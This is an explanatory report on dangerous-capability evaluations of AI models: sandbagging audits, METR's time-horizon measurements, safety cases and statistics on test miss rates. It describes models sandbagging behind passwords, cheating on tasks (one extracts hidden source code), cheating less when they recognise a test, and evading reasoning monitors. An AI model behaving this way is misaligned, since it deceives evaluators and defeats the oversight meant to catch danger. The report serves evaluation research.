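*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and its partners, tested whether investigators could find sandbagging without knowing in advance which models did it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models for a blue team of the same size to investigate. Two models underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to see whether these would raise false alarms.

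The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the five models and their test results. It classified one model correctly, while calling all five harmless would have been correct for three. The only model it recommended for release was a sandbagger, and it was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Its final score was two out of five. The team ran out of time to train the latter model on the relevant hacking test, and Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed it.

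| Check | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying different prompts | Mostly worked on simpler models in a practice game, but misled the team in the main game |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too |
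| Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse | Ineffective for removing or detecting sandbagging |

Training on a correct answer caused false alarms because harmless models also improved. This matters much less if the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do. The improvement is real capability whatever caused it, so she can train the model, retest it on different questions and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging.

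This method requires permission to train the model and at least one correct answer, which possibly nobody has for the most dangerous tasks. It may also work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on models with a password. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which may have made them unusually hard to detect because they did not reason openly about underperforming. The study had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, so it cannot provide a general detection rate. It does show that a competent team with several weeks of working time can do worse than chance.

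### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

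METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds three times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore too long for the agent under the first rule but within its reach under the other two.

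METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The first may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve fairly some of the tasks it cheated on. That estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the result is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

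Running the same tasks more times would have narrowed the intervals without showing which rule was right. The two lower estimates also depend on METR finding the cheating, because it would have counted any cheating it missed as success.

A better remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers on BrowseComp, a web research test, in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got eight of them right. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated the model's ability. Rerunning tasks is practical for a few short questions, but much harder when a model finds new flaws in tasks that take many hours.

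METR turned to other evidence, mainly benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on scores from the developer and on a trend that would not reveal a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

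The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR thought prompts and the exact wording of tasks could affect it. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (15%). OpenAI suggested that it had trained the model to be more persistent, which could lead it to use forbidden means to keep going.

### Whether visible cheating is reassuring

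METR found the cheating partly reassuring because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI found many of the incidents and told METR about them. OpenAI also avoided training the model against its written reasoning, since that could have taught it to conceal its intentions. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power. AISI's results partly support this view. GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't tell users it had cheated but acknowledged the cheating in its reasoning, so monitors that could read the reasoning worked better than those that saw only its actions.

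METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. The evidence since then could mean either that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. By late 2026, the start-up Gray Swan had tested how often models exploit flaws in their scoring. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of tests across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

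A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows why a low cheating rate can mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. But if the effect is general, tests that Fable 5.2 can identify as tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

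In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might behave differently under test. Evaluators have since observed models recognising tests, underperforming without saying so and cheating enough to make a major measurement unusable. Detection methods have improved, but by less than the problem has grown. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI notes that its evidence of weaker monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

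METR does not think a conventional test before release can show whether models are misbehaving less or hiding it better. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

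## Working out what a low score supports

Suppose an evaluator has chosen her dangers, built her tasks, worked hard to draw out the model's ability and checked for sandbagging and cheating. The model still scores low, and its developer wants to conclude that it is not dangerous. That conclusion needs at least five assumptions:

- Threats: the evaluator tested for every route by which the model could cause severe harm.
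- Tasks: a model that fails her tasks would also fail at the real thing.
- Elicitation: nobody who gets hold of the model will draw much more out of it than she did.
- Honesty: the model tried, and its developer did not tune it to fail.
- Time: no new tool, technique or further training will bring a large gain before the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a similar list in *Declare and Justify*. They count three assumptions for an existing model, treating honesty as part of elicitation, and seven for a forecast about future models. A forecast assumes, for instance, that warning signs appear before the danger does, and early enough for a scheduled test to fall between the two.

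If one of these assumptions fails, a model's low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe, though the model is not necessarily dangerous.

### How much danger a low score leaves

How much a low score lowers the chance that a model is dangerous depends on how often the tests are wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that the tests miss 30% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the tests would clear 30 of the 100 dangerous ones and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. A cleared model would therefore still have a 30/885 chance, about 3.4%, of being dangerous.

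After a low score, the chance that a model is dangerous is *πm* / (*πm* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)), where *π* is the chance of danger before testing, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the table, *f* is 5% throughout.

| Chance of danger before testing | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 24% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

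For a low score to reduce the probability that a model has a dangerous capability from 10% to 0.1%, the tests need a miss rate under 0.9%. The false-alarm rate makes little difference. With a 30% miss rate, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% only increases the probability after a low score from 3.4% to 4%.

Small doubts about the assumptions can add up to a miss rate of 30%. Suppose each of the five assumptions has a 7% chance of failing when a model is dangerous, independently of the others, and any one failure is enough to hide the danger. The miss rate is then 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. For the miss rate to fall below 0.9%, each assumption would have to fail less than 0.2% of the time.

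A second test helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent tests that each miss 30% of dangerous models will both miss only 9%, which leaves a 1.1% chance that a model with low scores on both is dangerous. But two hacking tests that use the same weak scaffold will tend to miss the same models, so the second adds little evidence.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate

To measure a miss rate, an evaluator would have to run her tests on models she knows to be dangerous and count how many the tests clear. The tests would have to catch more than 300 such models in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9%, and no such collection of models exists.

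Researchers have used substitutes, such as password-locked models, but these only show how often a method misses an ability that someone hid in a particular way. They don't measure the errors that arise when nobody thought of a route to harm, or when a task demands something a real attacker would not need. The probability of danger assigned before testing is also a guess. The calculation is therefore much more useful for working out how good the tests would have to be than for estimating the risk from a real model.

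### One bad outcome in 10,000

Apollo Research hoped that a mature field could guarantee that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 "under normal use conditions". If each trial has a probability *p* of a bad outcome, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials, because 0.9999^*n* must be less than 0.05. If one trial has a bad outcome, she needs about 47,000 in total. With 200 clean trials, she can rule out only rates above 1.5%.

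The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but test questions often meet neither condition. Anthropic noted in its statistical advice to evaluators that many evaluations contain groups of closely related questions. If an evaluator writes each question in ten wordings and the model always treats all ten alike, her 30,000 prompts amount to 3,000 trials, and she can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

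Attackers keep changing a prompt until it works, rather than picking prompts at random, and then they reuse it and share it with others. A guarantee about normal use doesn't cover these attacks, even if the evaluator drew her prompts from millions of ordinary conversations.

### METR's rule for repeating a test

METR's rule for repeated runs addresses only whether a model's score is below a chosen threshold. The evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold or treats the model as above it. METR had found that an agent's success could vary a great deal between runs, even with the same prompt and the model's randomness setting at zero.

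She also has to correct for choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the model's true score is exactly at the threshold. A single 95% interval will exclude the threshold by chance 5% of the time. If she checks after each of five equal rounds, at least one interval will exclude it about 14% of the time, and about half of those errors will wrongly place the model below the threshold. A developer who stops at the first good result takes advantage of these errors. One simple correction is to decide on five checks in advance and use a 99% interval for each, which keeps the total chance of an error at or below 5%.

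Under the rule, a developer with uncertain results must either do more runs or add safeguards. But extra runs don't help if the tasks are too few or unlike the real danger.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test may use a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, a billion answers would include 100,000 harmful ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred.

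An ordinary test records whether one answer to each query is harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that seems safe may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

Jones and colleagues found that −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest queries, tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of test queries have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold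 increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

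This partly solves the problem of having too few test queries. An evaluator with 1,000 queries can make a forecast for 100,000, provided that they come from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and they did not study attackers who adapt. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. The method forecasts how often a model will give a harmful answer that it can already produce. It would not reveal an ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with a new tool.

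### The case that tests cannot rule danger out

In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. A model that fails a test might still pass it with a better scaffold or more training.

Their best example comes from a hacking benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts, so an evaluator who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

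They also doubt that warning signs will come in time. A model may gain an easy skill and a dangerous one together if both depend on the same underlying improvement. A model that has most of the skills needed for an attack might also learn the missing ones from material in its prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart concede a good deal when the danger is misuse. Evaluators then only have to be better at finding dangerous uses than the people who might misuse the model, rather than find everything it could ever do. They can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model and testing a version without safeguards, while the public can use only a monitored service. If someone steals the weights, this advantage disappears. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state.

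They see much less hope for AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might use abilities that no person knows how to bring out, and evaluators cannot fine-tune a model on examples of an attack that nobody has invented. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone for very capable autonomous systems, but a weaker one against a claim about a current model that repeatedly fails at ordinary steps any plan would need, such as keeping a server running.

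Barnett and Thiergart cite Gabriel Mukobi's *Reasons to doubt the impact of AI risk evaluations* (2024) among earlier discussions of the limits of testing.

The main disagreement is over the miss rate, meaning how often evaluators give a dangerous model a low score. Nobody in this debate claims that a low score proves safety. A low score is strong evidence of safety if good evaluators miss one dangerous model in a hundred, but weak evidence if they miss one in three. The Naptime result shows that the miss rate can be high when evaluators put little work into elicitation, but not how high it remains when they do that work well.

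A high score can also be hard to interpret. Early in 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not mature enough for the role people expected them to play. It asked for tests that could "rule in" serious risks, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Most existing tests could only help to rule a danger out, and several developers soon had models that scored too high for the tests to do that.

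### Safety cases built on inability

Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind a reassuring result and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, high-risk development would stop. The rule would be drastic, since Barnett and Thiergart believed many of the assumptions could not be justified at the time.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar but more flexible proposal. An institution would have to support its claim, rely on it no further than the evidence allows, and give others a way to challenge it. The evidence required would depend partly on how severe and reversible an error would be.

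Other industries already have a format for such arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers should keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains as the developer arguing that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

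Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out for hacking. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and from AISI. Their argument runs from the broadest claim down to the test results:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. To support this, the developer lists ways in which attackers could use the model, starting with those that demand the least skill. In one, a technical person with no security training uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
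3. The developer chooses tasks to stand for each of these, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and sets a score that would show the model raising this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. The model stays below that score in every kind of test that matters, for example when it works as an agent and when it helps a person.

Each step needs its own support. Experts might confirm that the exercises are good stand-ins, and outsiders might review the transcripts for signs of weak elicitation. The developer also writes down "defeaters", reasons a step might fail. For instance, evaluators might choose tasks that the model does badly on, some attack methods are secret, and a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators.

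A model might enable new methods of attack as well as known ones. Evaluators can't write tests for attacks that nobody has foreseen, so Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to watch for them after release and be ready to withdraw the model. They admit that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to take a product off the market.

The template still assumes, without evidence, that the developer has considered every important aspect of the tasks and every source of weak elicitation. Goemans and colleagues also left out numerical risk thresholds, since these would suggest more precision than the methods had. They reply to sceptics that even an imperfect case makes people reason more carefully and shows exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to write safety cases, though a clearly written argument can still have a false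 premise.

### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max applies such an argument to a real model. METR concluded that this model and those OpenAI was likely to develop over the next six months would pose little risk of an AI takeover by the two routes it considered. METR drew on test scores, the trend in earlier scores and statements from OpenAI.

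| Assumption | What METR relied on | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Two routes: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that replicates beyond human control | METR did not assess misuse or most kinds of sabotage inside an AI company |
| Tasks | About 170 tasks, mostly in software, and the observation that agents do worse in messier settings | METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours |
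| Elicitation | Up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and OpenAI's word that it had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | Another scaffold might do better |
| Honesty | No sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts, and OpenAI's word that it had not suppressed relevant abilities | The model could probably tell that it was being tested |
| Time | A six-month projection from the past trend | A breakthrough or an unusually large training run could break the trend |

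The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes of its predecessor, GPT-5. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, so rerunning the same tasks would not have narrowed the interval much.

METR then checked whether its own choices had made the score too low. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and it had identified seven faulty tasks. Counting those runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from worrying.

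To project future time horizons, METR drew many random samples from its data. For each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, then extended the trend. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as its upper bound, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

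METR had to judge what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. Such a model would still fail at least half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours. To speed up research tenfold, people would have to spend at most a tenth of the time they spend now, and METR thought that checking and correcting an AI's code would alone take longer than that in some areas. It also expected that an AI system would need to be much more reliable than this to hide from police and fraud investigators.

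These judgements are plausible, but they are based on experience with earlier agents, which could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Later scores do not show whether the projection was sound, because METR did not trust any of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had not verified OpenAI's statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true. It also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its private information. METR said it had not changed any conclusion because of OpenAI's review, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

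### What outsiders need to see

METR listed OpenAI's assurances and the ways it might be wrong, so readers can question each one. Many reports contain much less. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about written and computer-based tests of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat: which danger the test concerns, what score would count as strong evidence for or against it, and a sample question with an answer.
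- Construction: how many questions there are, who wrote and checked them, and how graders marked the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the evaluators tried to raise its score.
- Performance: typical or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- Baseline: how well people did, who they were and how their test differed from the model's.
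- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions about future models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

In one of the organizations' example answers, a developer states before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. Science students average 60% on the test, which is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more tests. Stating this in advance makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

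Developers can leave out details that might help someone make a weapon, but they should then show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement about them.

STREAM grades how well developers report a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a useless test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was useless.

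In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, all published before STREAM existed. All three researchers had helped write the standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

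Missing details can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test that asked for a single right answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's makers used the harder standard form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

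Of the 23 summarised criteria, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave full details of elicitation, which an outsider would need to judge whether a low score reflected the model's limited capability or too little effort in testing it. No developer said specifically what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

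## Building a capability scale that predicts the next model

A safety case built on inability covers only the model tested. The developer will soon have another model, and a pass mark does little to predict how it will perform. Suppose three successive models each attempt the server repair ten times and succeed 0, 2 and 5 times. If the pass mark is six, the evaluator records three failures, though the fourth model may well pass. The success rates show a trend, but they can't go above ten in ten, and they measure only one kind of repair.

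METR wanted a score that rises in even steps as models improve, from easy tasks to very hard ones. A developer could extrapolate such a score to its next model, study how it grows with training compute, and state a safety margin in the same units.

### METR's score of March 2024

In its 2024 protocol, METR sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level *L* holds tasks of 4^*L* to 4^(*L*+1) minutes, so tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. The evaluator averages the agent's success over repeated runs of each task, then over the tasks in each level, and adds up the seven averages. The table shows this calculation for METR's first example, an invented agent.

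| Level | Human time | Success rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 0.8 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 0.5 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 0.1 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | 0 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | 0 | 3.34 |

The total, about 3.34, is the agent's level *L*. The evaluator converts it to hours with *H* = 4^*L* / 60, which gives 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours.

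For example, an agent that completes every task up to an hour long and nothing longer scores 1 at levels 0, 1 and 2, and 0 at every higher level. Its *L* is therefore 3, and its *H* is 4^3, or 64 minutes, which is almost exactly where it starts to fail. Most agents get worse gradually as tasks get longer, and for them *H* is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. An extra half point of *L* doubles *H* anywhere on the scale.

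Each level has the same weight however many tasks it contains, so METR could add tasks without shifting every model's expected score. But the top levels contain few tasks, and if one of them has only a single task, an agent that learns to do it gains a whole point of *L*, which quadruples its score in hours.

Agents with very different abilities can also get similar scores. Another of METR's hypothetical agents completes only 70% of level 1 tasks but 20% of the month-long tasks at level 6. It scores 2.8 hours, more than the first agent. METR told evaluators to treat a score like this as misleading.

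METR chose human time partly because it is fairly objective, and partly because a model will do worse on longer tasks if its main weakness is making mistakes at a steady rate. But METR had not verified the scale. It wanted experiments to show that the score rises smoothly with effective compute, or that it matches evaluators' best guesses about how dangerous different models are.

### The fitted time horizon

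A year later METR replaced the sum with a fitted curve. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts.

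Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this curve to its results:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's results most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, but a task's difficulty is measured by timing people rather than by how often models fail it.

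If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For real models, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happen to suit AI models would make every horizon too long but hardly change the growth rate. Extending the trend, they expected models to reach a horizon of 167 hours, one working month, around mid-2029, or sooner if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

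The 2024 score and the 2025 time horizon are both in hours of human work, but they are not interchangeable. They nearly agree for an agent whose success declines evenly around the halfway point. But suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks at every level. The 2024 formula gives an *L* of 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and a score of 5.6 hours, because METR assumed that an agent fails everything longer than 256 hours. Under the 2025 method, the agent has no 50% horizon, because its success rate never falls to 50%. The two measures also use different sets of tasks. METR's bound on the risk from models scoring under an hour therefore applies only to the 2024 score, not to a one-hour time horizon.

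### Other scales

In 2024 Mary Phuong's team at Google DeepMind tried to learn more from tasks that a model fails. They measured, in bits, how much expert help the model needed to finish. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so an expert who picks the right next step out of eight supplies three bits. A model that needs three bits is much closer to succeeding than one that needs thirty, though both would score zero on an ordinary test. If the number of bits needed fell steadily from one model to the next, a developer would have warning before the first success. But the developer would need measurements from several generations of models to know how fast it falls.

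In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores on existing benchmarks. Their best methods extrapolate a model's general ability from its release date with a straight line, then convert that ability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The researchers measured ability either as the main statistical factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks or as its Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers.

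They tested the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points with the statistical factor, 9.5 with Elo, and 12.5 when predicting directly from the release date. This was a real test on later models, but it used ordinary benchmarks, such as a version of MMLU, rather than tests of agents.

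They then used Elo to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they expected 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, they expected 55% and 66%. The 33-point gap on the software problems is several times the error in the earlier check, so misjudging elicitation can cause a much larger forecasting error than misjudging the trend.

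*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale with eighteen. The team included Burden, who had urged evaluators to learn from cognitive science. A language model rated how much each of 16,108 questions requires abilities such as logical reasoning, as well as knowledge of different fields. Most scales run from 0 to 5 or above. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like a 50% time horizon. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however much it knows.

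Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for kinds of task absent from its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. The program could help an evaluator predict how a model that has already been tested will do on a new task, but she would have to test the next model on the questions before predicting anything about it.

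### Revisions and the ceiling in 2026

METR's time horizon became the best known of these scales, and its weaknesses grew as models approached its longest tasks. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score, even by accident, by training on those topics.

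In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models lower and newer ones higher, recent progress looked faster:

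| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR had not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The choice of doubling time greatly affects how long a safety margin lasts. Suppose a developer keeps its models at a quarter of the horizon it considers dangerous, so that two doublings would use up the margin. The margin would last about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 196 days, but only about six months if it doubles every 89 days.

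In March, METR (2026) announced that it had fixed a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the estimate depended heavily on choices METR could reasonably have made differently. On the private tasks alone, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR thought the difference showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

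METR also tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a curve with only one slope has to be shallow to fit those failures. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that about 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too long, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

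Opus 4.6 also gives a rough check on how well the trend predicts new models. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Ten months of growth at the long-run 207-day rate would give about 5.5 hours, and the 89-day rate would give about 21. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or about 7 on the private tasks. Someone planning safeguards from the long-run trend would have expected a model this capable to arrive later, but both forecasts were within about a factor of three of either measurement.

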